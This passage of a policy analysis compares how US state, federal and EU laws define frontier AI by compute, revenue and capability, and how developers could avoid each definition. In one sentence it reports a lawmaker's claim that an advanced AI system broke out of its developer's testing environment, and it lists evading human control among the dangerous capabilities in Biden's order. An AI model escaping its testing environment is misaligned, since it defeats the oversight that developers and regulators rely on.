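Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million narrowed the law less than it seems to, because the final law also places some duties on developers below the threshold. The committee had added the $100 million figure in July to spare smaller startups, according to its July 2025 analysis, and a developer below it would have had no duties as a "large developer". Under the final law, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report on it and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish a detailed safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A startup that trains a frontier model and earned $60 million the previous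 year would have been exempt under the July amendments but has the lighter duties under the final law.

Leaving out smaller models was a clearer loss. Under the July text, a developer that had trained one model using more than 10²⁶ operations also had to consider the catastrophic risks of its other general-purpose models. Now it can release a capable model without reporting on it if training took less computing power than that.

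From 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer", but adding developers with fewer resources, or ones well behind the frontier, would have required new legislation. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations, the first of which are due by January 1, 2027. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. It may suggest criteria based on what models can do, but the legislature would have to pass them.

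Legislators also rewrote the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines what developers must assess. They broadened it by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but they narrowed its coverage of cyberattacks. The July text included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the final text counts an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker bring down a power grid may therefore fall outside the definition.

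### Who wanted the California changes

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported it along with a large coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups.

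The committee's statement is strong evidence that opponents caused the narrowing as a whole. Taking away the Attorney General's power also went against the governor's experts, who had advised policymakers to ensure that someone could update the thresholds and even replace the metrics, so that change is harder to attribute to a shared source.

It is much less clear who wanted the higher revenue threshold. In a joint letter, the California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that the bill covered too few companies. They argued that risk depends on the model rather than the size of its developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The experts had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. Large technology companies also had a commercial interest in having smaller rivals covered, as drone companies did when they asked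 Congress to regulate hobbyists.

The letter was right about the risk. Exempting small companies makes sense when compliance would take up much of their budget, but a startup that can spend about $140 million on computing can afford to write a safety framework. Revenue also lags, because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's figure. A developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion in one year keeps the lighter duties until the following January.

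Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not evidence that it wrote the bill. It told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so the law would require little change from the company and would bind competitors that might otherwise cut back on those practices. The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. The newspaper also requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry. Wiener did not respond, and the legislature declined to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

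### New York drops its distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, regardless of revenue.

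The bill included provisions against several kinds of avoidance. Developers had to value their computing at average cloud prices, so a company with its own data centres could not report an artificially low cost. Anyone who bought full rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The bill also covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing and were made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

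Suppose the startup has its large model write 10 trillion tokens of text, and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

At the prices above, this costs about $5.8 million, just enough for New York's original bill to cover the small model. The computation used to train the model is about a twenty-fourth of California's threshold. The EU's AI Act might still cover it, because the act's preamble also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Generating the text with the large model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10²⁴ in all, which brings the total to 1.22 × 10²⁵.

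New York's clause applied only to "supervised" techniques, and a developer could have tried to avoid it by arguing that its small model was too much worse than the large one to count as similar. Neither state's law now has a similar clause. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with nearly the same words as SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act that month on the understanding that legislators would amend it.

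The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same thresholds as California, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but no distillation clause. However, the amendment broadened the law in places by expressly counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and by removing the $100 million cost requirement, so a developer can't escape the law just because computing gets cheaper. A state office can write rules to implement the law, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) does not mention changing the definitions.

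Industry put heavy pressure on New York. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, ran advertisements attacking one of the bill's sponsors. The other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that negotiators "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect her decisions.

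The match between the two states' texts shows only that New York copied California. Sources also told Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that Hochul's proposal went further than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had sought, and that the group had preferred some of the original wording. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the closer match with California for reducing "patchwork policy". That is a fair argument for using the same forms and deadlines in both states, since duplicate paperwork does not improve safety, but a weaker one for dropping the distillation clause, which covered models that California had left out.

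### Federal bills in 2026

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Congress is considering whether to override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It used the 10²⁶ threshold but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from the lighter duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

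These two provisions would have left a gap, because the federal duties covered only frontier models while the ban on state laws covered the development of any AI model. The startup's distilled model would have fallen outside the draft's frontier rules, but states could not have written development rules for it either. Congress left a similar gap for swaps in 2000, when it removed them from one set of rules without putting them under another.

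In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and measures a developer's size by both revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test covers companies that rely on investors' money, which California's revenue test misses, but a developer must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and has no revenue is not "large".

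The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must choose levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, it would make sense to lower the threshold, but the official would have no power to do so.

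Suppose the startup has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and earned its first $60 million last year. Its two models would have the following status:

| Law or bill | Large model, 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Distilled model, 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk if the synthetic text counts |
| California's SB 53 | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | Full duties, if reinforcement learning counts | Covered on the same condition |
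| RAISE Act as amended | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Safety framework and yearly audit | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23. In late November CCIA was still campaigning for a single national rulebook while Congress weighed a "floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would normally let states add stricter rules.

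### The case for counting compute

A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, because it has to obtain the chips. A law with a computing threshold can therefore apply while the model is in training, whereas a test of what the model can do can't be run until there is something to test. This matters if models can cause harm before release. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

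Large amounts of computing are also hard to hide. At the speed assumed above, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which generate invoices and electricity bills. SB 1047 would have taken advantage of this visibility by requiring data-centre operators to assess whether customers planned to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California relies more on developers' own figures.

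More computing power has generally produced more capable models, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under the law's threshold may end up with a worse product.

### Where compute is a poor guide

That price falls as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, says that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the estimate is:

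6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the California committee's analysis names R1 among its examples of modern frontier models. But R1 is not a "frontier model" under the bill the committee was analysing unless its additional training took nearly 30 times as much computing power as V3's training.

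A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers will pass 10²⁶ operations, including some far behind the leaders. Adding a cost requirement, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did, keeps those developers out but lets more of the capable models escape the law. If the price of computing halves, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million instead of $140 million, and the law no longer covers it, although it is just as capable.

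Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model uses to answer a question. According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test of abstract puzzles, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024 and about 88% with roughly 172 times as much computing. Its training compute was the same both times. New York's original bill didn't address this in its definition, but it required large developers to describe how they tested whether extra computing power could make a model more dangerous, which helps only with models that the definition already covers.

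Newsom's worry about small, specialised models is harder to address with any numerical threshold. The committee describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI drug-design system to search for toxic molecules. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 potential chemical weapons. Lowering California's threshold would not bring such a system under SB 53, because the law covers only "foundation models", which must be general in their output and adaptable to many tasks.

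Compute can still help regulators decide which developers to examine first. Given these limits, though, the power to bring models below the threshold under the law is valuable, and of the laws in the table, only the EU's gives a regulator that power. Even in the EU, someone has to notice the model and persuade the Commission to act.

### The White House accord

An agreement can avoid the problem of thresholds by naming the companies it covers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Signatories can't escape their commitments by training a slightly smaller model. But a company can stay out by not signing, and the accord does not automatically extend to a new developer that catches up with the signatories.

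The administration now calls AI of every kind "Super Intelligence," but the new name did not change the legal definition of AI. The same legal duties apply to the spreadsheet software in a government office as before, even though the new name may now cover it.

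## Which kinds of definition held up

Legislators and agencies used seven kinds of definition in these nine disputes, including one that names companies, as the White House accord does. The table rates each kind on the four tests of a robust definition, using one case per kind.

| Design and case | Text survived lobbying? | Avoidance costly? | Quick to repair? | Covered the harm and little else? |
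|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of methods: USDA's plant-pest trigger | Yes, the 1987 text is back in force | No, a gene gun was enough | No | No, it misses most CRISPR crops |
| Purpose test: the US hobby exemption for drones | No, Congress repealed it after six years | No, officials could rarely tell why someone was flying | No | Less and less, as beginners bought camera drones |
| Numerical threshold: drone weight | Yes in the US | Partly, DJI had to build a lighter drone | Yes in Japan | Yes for falling drones, no for tracing owners |
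| Broad wording with carve-outs: the EU's GMO directive | Yes, since 2001 | Yes, new methods stayed covered | No | No, it also covered plants identical to exempt ones |
| Detectability: US labels for bioengineered food | No, USDA adopted the exclusion that industry wanted | No, ordinary refining was enough | No | Only if the label is about the food rather than the crop |
| Human involvement: California's rule on automated decisions | No, "facilitate" became "replace" | Only if reviewers do the work | Unknown, the duties start in 2027 | Partly, it exempts rankings that a recruiter properly reviews |
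| Named firms: the White House accord | Too early to tell | No, a firm can decline to sign | Only if new firms agree to sign | No, it misses developers that catch up later |

No type of definition passes all four tests, and the ratings are rough. All nine disputes attracted attention because of a fight over wording, so they don't show how often a definition works for decades without dispute. The ratings for definitions based on detectability and for definitions that name firms rest on one case each. It is also rarely possible to know what different wording would have done. For example, the CFTC might not have demanded collateral from AIG even if Congress had let it.

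Industry may have been right even where the table has a "no". Swap dealers did need legal certainty, and there is a good case that two chemically identical bags of sugar should carry the same label. Industry was also often divided. Seed companies wanted edited crops exempted while grain handlers worried about losing export markets, so either result would have looked like a lobbying victory.

### Broad wording and its exceptions

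Broad definitions held up better, judged by whether they still cover new versions of what they were written for. A 249-gram drone is still an aircraft, and CRISPR-edited wheat is still a GMO under the EU's definition, but CRISPR crops fell outside USDA's plant-pest trigger without any change to its wording. A definition's age is a poor measure of its success, since the plant-pest trigger is older than the EU's definition and most new American crops fall outside it.

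Timing may partly explain which definitions held up. Congress defined aircraft before anyone sold camera drones, and the EU defined GMOs before CRISPR, so the firms that would later object weren't there to lobby. But the broad definition in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act covered software that banks and government agencies already used, and governments narrowed it within months.

Once a broad definition is in force, lobbying shifts to its exceptions. Hobbyists could not narrow the definition of "aircraft", but they persuaded Congress to stop the FAA from making rules for model aircraft. The least damaging exceptions moved a product to another set of rules, as the 2010 swap definition does with futures and securities. By contrast, the energy exemption of 2000 left private trades almost unregulated.

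It also matters who can add an exception. Berkovitz (2018) warned in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception* that the exception for small dealers "would swallow the swap dealer definition" if the CFTC could use it to leave out whole categories of swap. The December 2025 staff letter on energy swaps suggests he was right to worry.

### What breadth costs

Broad wording can cover people whom nobody meant to regulate. *You Might Be a Robot* (Casey and Lemley, 2020) gives the example of California's law on social media bots, which defines "bot" so broadly that it might cover anyone carrying a smartphone. A regulator can also reinterpret an old definition to cover a new business. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objects to how the FAA treated Flytenow, a company that wanted to offer an "Uber for planes". Private pilots had long used airport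 bulletin boards to find passengers who would share the cost of a flight. When Flytenow tried to do something similar, the FAA reinterpreted its definition of a "common carrier" to prohibit it.

Kalshi, unusually, wants to be covered. The part of the swap definition that deals with events is broad enough to include a football bet, and a federal licence might free Kalshi from state gambling law. Firms are likely to seek coverage under a broad definition whenever it would displace a stricter law. A legislature that writes one therefore has to check which other laws will stop applying to what it covers. Congress seems not to have done this for sports bets in 2010.

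### Do thresholds fail because of the number or the product?

A threshold can fail because someone chose the wrong number, or because firms make products that fall just below it. The swap-dealer limit is an example of the first problem, and the drone limit is an example of the second. Whether or not $8 billion was the right number for swap dealers, it was 80 times the limit the agencies first proposed, and no dealer could have gained as much by trimming its business to stay under a limit.

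Economists study the second problem by looking for "bunching", an unusual number of firms just below a threshold. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) looked for it among American banks. The Dodd-Frank Act gave banks extra duties, such as annual stress tests, once their assets passed $10 billion, and more at $50 billion. The study used about 40,000 quarterly records from 2001 to 2019, from banks with at least $1 billion in assets. After the act, banks clustered below both thresholds, which they had not done before. They did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion after the act, so a preference for round numbers can't explain this.

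The study then used the clustering to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that would naturally grow a little past $10 billion can accept the extra duties or stay small and give up some profit. In the study's model, the share of profit it gives up by staying small is:

share lost = 1 − (1 + d) × e⁻ᵈ, where d = ln(preferred size ÷ threshold)

Alvero and colleagues estimated that the duties that apply to banks at $10 billion in assets cost the equivalent of 0.41% of annual profits. A bank that would prefer to have $10.5 billion loses about 0.12% of its profit by stopping at $10 billion, so it is better off staying small. One that would prefer $15 billion loses about 6.3%, so it is better off growing. By the same formula, the break-even point is a preferred size of about $11 billion. The additional duties at $50 billion cost another 0.11%, which puts the break-even point there at about $52.4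 billion.

For a $50 billion bank, the two costs total about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. That is far less than banks' own estimates, which the study suggests they may have inflated to win lighter rules. The result depends on assumptions, chiefly that regulation works like a tax on profits and that bank sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve, though a different curve gave similar results. The result is a reason to be cautious about other figures that firms supply, such as the $8 million to $10 million that one bank group gave for registering as a swap dealer.

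In 2019 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared bank sizes before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. The clustering of banks just below $50 billion faded, and new clusters appeared just below $100 billion and, less clearly, $250 billion. Banks also grew past $50 billion about twice as often as before. Five banks still grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

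Evidence from outside banking is more mixed. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examined a $75 million threshold under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law of 2002. The threshold applies to a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. Bunching was modest after the act, and there was almost none by 2010–2015. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant bunching at several thresholds and estimated the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of the median public company's market value.

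The two studies are hard to reconcile on cost. The Sarbanes-Oxley study warns that bunching alone cannot show the cost of compliance, because nobody can observe what a company spends on keeping its float down. Bunching is good evidence that firms react to a threshold, but any estimate of the cost depends on the model used to calculate it.

Some bunching at legal thresholds exists only in what firms report. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used firm sizes around that threshold to estimate what the laws cost. But *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* found the distortion in the sizes that employers declare to the tax authorities, and not in social security records of individual workers. A large share of the employers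 had apparently misreported their size, which carried little risk of punishment. California's training-compute threshold also relies heavily on developers' own figures, whereas anyone with a kitchen scale can check a drone's weight.

On this evidence, setting a threshold at the wrong number usually does more harm than firms bunching just below it. In the banking model, the $10 billion threshold holds back banks that would otherwise be up to about a tenth larger, while lobbying can make a threshold several times higher. The exception is a threshold on something customers don't care about, because firms can stay below it without losing sales. A bank that stays small gives up loans and the profit on them, but DJI could make a camera drone lighter and still sell it, because nobody buys one for its weight. Training compute used to look more like a bank's assets, because a model trained with less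 of it was usually worse. Distillation makes compute look more like a drone's weight, because developers can now train a good model with less.

A numerical threshold can also go out of date. In June 2026, bank associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise the 2019 thresholds to account for growth and inflation, and then to index them automatically (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Zywicki (2026) argues in *Regulatory Tripwires* that without indexing, a law gradually covers more firms even though nobody has decided that it should. This is a fair argument for adjusting thresholds set in dollars, but it doesn't work for training compute, where cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold and more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

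Zywicki also wants to replace sudden jumps in regulation with gradual steps. The 2019 banking rules moved in that direction, but banks still bunched below the new thresholds. Another option is to set different thresholds for different risks. The CFTC's dealer rule, for example, has a separate limit of only $25 million for swaps with "special entities", which include cities and pension plans. The CFTC could have set a separate limit for energy swaps too, as some critics had asked.

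### How long repairs took

The next table measures each repair from the event that exposed the problem. Some of the gaps had been open for much longer.

| Problem | Exposed by | Text changed | Delay | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little oversight of energy trading platforms | Amaranth's losses, 2006 | 2008 | 2 years | Congress, in part |
| Financial swaps outside regulation | AIG's rescue, 2008 | 2010 | 2 years | Congress |
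| FAA unable to register model aircraft | Taylor's court victory, May 2017 | December 2017 | 7 months | Congress |
| 199-gram drone below Japan's limit | Mavic Mini, 2019 | June 2022 | Under 3 years | Transport ministry |
| Gene-gun grass outside USDA's rule | Scotts' bluegrass, July 2011 | May 2020 | 9 years | USDA, until a court struck the rule down in 2024 |
| Edited crops under full EU GMO rules | Court ruling, July 2018 | June 2026 | 8 years, and 2 more before it applies | EU legislators |
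| Refined food exempt from US labels | USDA's rule, 2018 | October 2025 | 7 years | A court, which left the new wording to USDA |

These cases only partly support the usual advice to let an agency repair legal definitions because legislatures are slow. Congress made the fastest repair of all, and it acted within about two years each time it was responding to a collapse, a scandal or a court defeat. Without such an event, legislators took much longer, as the European seed industry found. The swap exclusion had also been in force for almost eight years before AIG's rescue.

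USDA could have rewritten its plant rule at any time, and had said in 2004 that it might. It took nine years after the bluegrass decision to do so, and the new rule lasted less than five. Japan's ministry was quicker, probably because it only had to change a number and was already about to start compulsory registration. New wording needs reasons that will stand up in court, and USDA's third attempt at reform failed because its reasons did not.

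A scheduled review helps by forcing an agency to collect evidence. The 2012 dealer rule required CFTC staff to publish a report on the threshold. The final version, in August 2016, found that about 96% of the swap transactions it analysed already involved a registered dealer, according to the CFTC. But the review gave the agency grounds for cancelling a reduction in the threshold that would otherwise have happened automatically, so the rule was not tightened.

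Courts can change a legal definition without the agreement of an agency or legislature, but they mostly do so by removing text. When a judge struck down USDA's 2020 plant rule, the 1987 definition came back into force, including the gap that Scotts had used.

### Were anti-evasion clauses used?

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the CFTC adopted a rule against conducting business outside the United States to wilfully evade the law. It first used the rule in a 2023 case against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to a speech by its enforcement director (McGinley (2024), in *Trends in the CFTC's Recent Crypto Enforcement Actions*). The agency alleged that Binance had told American customers to hide their location with virtual private networks and had coached companies to trade through shell companies. Binance agreed to pay $2.85 billion in the CFTC's case.

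If Binance was the first case under this rule, the CFTC did not use it a decade earlier, when large US banks removed the guarantees from their foreign affiliates' swaps. The banks did this openly and their customers really lost a legal claim, so it is much harder to call wilful evasion than telling customers to disguise where they live.

The rule covers only activity abroad, so it would not have applied to ICE's conversion of energy swaps into futures. The regulator helped with that conversion. Three days before it, CFTC staff issued a letter, *Time-Limited No-Action Relief* (2012), that temporarily left certain cleared commodity swaps out of the dealer count. ICE had more than 760 cleared energy contracts, according to the National Law Review. IntercontinentalExchange (2012) attributed the earlier conversion date to its customers' "strong preference" for futures. Its rival CME made a similar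 change to some 500 contracts on the same day as ICE, according to Osipovich in *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives*.

A firm with a plausible commercial reason for a change therefore faces little risk from a clause that requires proof of intent. The agency must also be willing to enforce the clause, and in 2025 the CFTC's leaders were trying to end what they called "regulation by enforcement", according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

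Specific counting rules look more useful. A gas company can't escape the dealer threshold by splitting in two, because each half must count the other's swaps, whatever the reason for the split. California's rule that later training counts toward a model's training total works the same way. But drafters have to foresee each method of avoidance, and nobody foresaw that a bank would delete its guarantees.

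### What scholars recommend

Casey and Lemley doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They advise lawmakers to regulate behaviour instead of things ("verbs, not nouns") and let courts decide case by case what counts as a robot. If a law must have a definition, they want regulators to write it and to treat it as temporary.

Drones provide the best evidence that rules about conduct hold up. The ban on reckless flying applied to Raphael Pirker's plane in 2011 and applies to a 249-gram drone today, because it concerns what the pilot does. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that general law, such as liability for causing harm, will outlast rules written for one technology, which are brittle and easy for large firms to capture. USDA's plant-pest trigger for regulating genetically modified organisms is a clear example of a brittle rule.

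A ban on reckless conduct mostly works after someone has been reckless. Registration, audits and safety tests have to happen beforehand, so the law must define the things it covers for people to know in advance whether they have to comply. Deciding case by case can also be slow and inconsistent. In 2026 three federal appeals courts considered whether Kalshi's sports contracts were swaps, and they disagreed. A regulator's definition is not always better for being temporary, either. The CFTC opposed Kalshi in 2024 and was suing states on behalf of prediction markets two years later, under the same statute.

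Schuett thinks lawmakers could write better definitions if they avoided the term AI and defined the sources of risk instead. He wants a definition to be precise, neither too broad nor too narrow, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to cover new technology. He rates definitions based on a technique or an application as precise and easy to apply, but is unsure whether those based on a technique will last.

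The plant-pest trigger suggests that they won't. The rating for applications seems too generous, because an officer watching a drone can't see whether its pilot is being paid, and New York's hiring law shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn what an employer uses a program for. An application is easy to verify only when the use is visible or the firm has to keep records of it.

Schuett's main proposal is to combine elements. His example is a law that applies to facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This would leave out many harmless systems, but a developer could escape the law by avoiding any one of the three conditions. Switching to another training method might be the easiest way.

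The same technique works much better in an exemption, where each added condition makes the rules harder to escape. A company can't qualify by changing only what is easiest to change. A hobbyist had to meet all five conditions of section 336 to be exempt from new FAA rules. To qualify for the EU's exemption, an edited plant must stay within the limits on DNA changes and have no intended herbicide tolerance.

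## Defining frontier AI by what it can do

A definition based on what a model can do would close some of the gaps in compute and revenue thresholds. It could cover a dangerous model even if the model cost little to train, and a developer couldn't avoid it by changing methods, the way Scotts avoided USDA's plant-pest trigger by using a gene gun. Governments have already written several definitions of this kind, but they have mostly relied on training compute to apply them.

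### What the existing texts say

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the harm it could do. The definition covered large, broadly useful models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

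The order didn't specify how well a model had to perform. Until officials could work that out, companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use its compute threshold as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

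At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, many later models qualify. If it means the date when the definition is applied, a model stops qualifying when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before.

The EU's AI Act has the same difficulty. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to measure them but doesn't name any. In practice, classification depends mostly on whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes it has these capabilities.

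Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model below that number:

- The number of parameters, the training data and the training compute.
- The kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images.
- Test results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use.
- The number of businesses and other users it has.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission uses to designate general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk. Only two of them, the model's input and output modalities and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, describe what a model can do. Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider after six months if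 there are new reasons. The Commission can change both the Annex XIII criteria and the compute threshold without new legislation.

California's SB 53 lets large developers set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess those thresholds. A developer must follow its framework, but can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier text defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and legislators merged that definition into "catastrophic risk" as one of their concessions to opponents.

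Lawmakers had a good reason to let developers set their own thresholds, because there was no agreed test to put in the law. But two companies with equally capable models can set different thresholds, and the less cautious one will have to do less to comply.

### Measuring "high-impact capabilities"

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on how to apply the Act to general-purpose models. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), derives a formula from the scores of more than 30 models on four public benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA-diamond), mathematical reasoning (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval).

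Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. The study used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. With rounded weights, the result was:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its example of a reference model, which put the threshold at 0.99.

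Suppose a startup's model gets 70%, 45%, 50% and 90% on the four tests:

2.60 × 0.70 + 3.27 × 0.45 + 2.30 × 0.50 + 1.98 × 0.90 − 5.25 ≈ 0.97

The model is exempt, but only just. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and two more correct answers would raise the score to about 1.01.

The method is cheap. Hobbhahn and his co-authors suggest excluding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run, and a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The method's main weakness is that it measures general ability rather than danger. Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model well behind the frontier might still help with cyberattacks or nuclear attacks.

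Vanschoren therefore recommends a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. These benchmarks are less mature, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. To save money, developers would run the costlier ones only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. The second condition brings back a purpose test, and a mediocre model that is good at designing toxins could meet neither condition if its developer sells it for a lower-risk use.

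A third study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes counting the people who use a model directly. This measure suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users even if the model is far from the frontier.

The Commission seems in no hurry to act on this work. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but had "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a summary of a press report on an internal note. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass it.

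### A sample definition and five ways around it

Suppose a legislature adopts this definition:

> "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model that completes at least half of the tasks in the Schedule.

The Schedule contains 20 tasks, such as breaking into a test network or correcting a laboratory procedure. The startup's newest model completes 11 of them when it has ordinary software tools and three attempts at each task. The table shows invented but plausible results of five changes:

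| Change | Tasks completed | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | Yes |
| Harder tasks replace two that the model can do | 9 | No |
| One attempt at each task instead of three | 5 | No |
| No software tools | 6 | No |
| Refusals count as failures | 4 | No |
| The startup releases a copy saved earlier in training | 9 | No |

In every row but the last, the model is the same.

**Choice of tasks.** Developers know their models best, so legislators would want their advice on the Schedule. The startup could truthfully point out that the answers to two tasks have leaked onto the internet, and suggest replacements that its model fails. Hobbhahn and colleagues want an expert group to oversee the selection, which would help. They also want any tests that developers run themselves to be public. This is sensible for mathematics but not for biological weapons, where publishing a good test could be dangerous.

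**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for instance by improving the prompts or allowing more attempts. If the model has a 23% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three is:

1 − 0.77³ ≈ 54%

That is about 11 tasks out of 20, compared with about 5 on a single attempt. Either rule could be right, because a hacker can usually try again but may get only one chance if the attack alerts the defenders.

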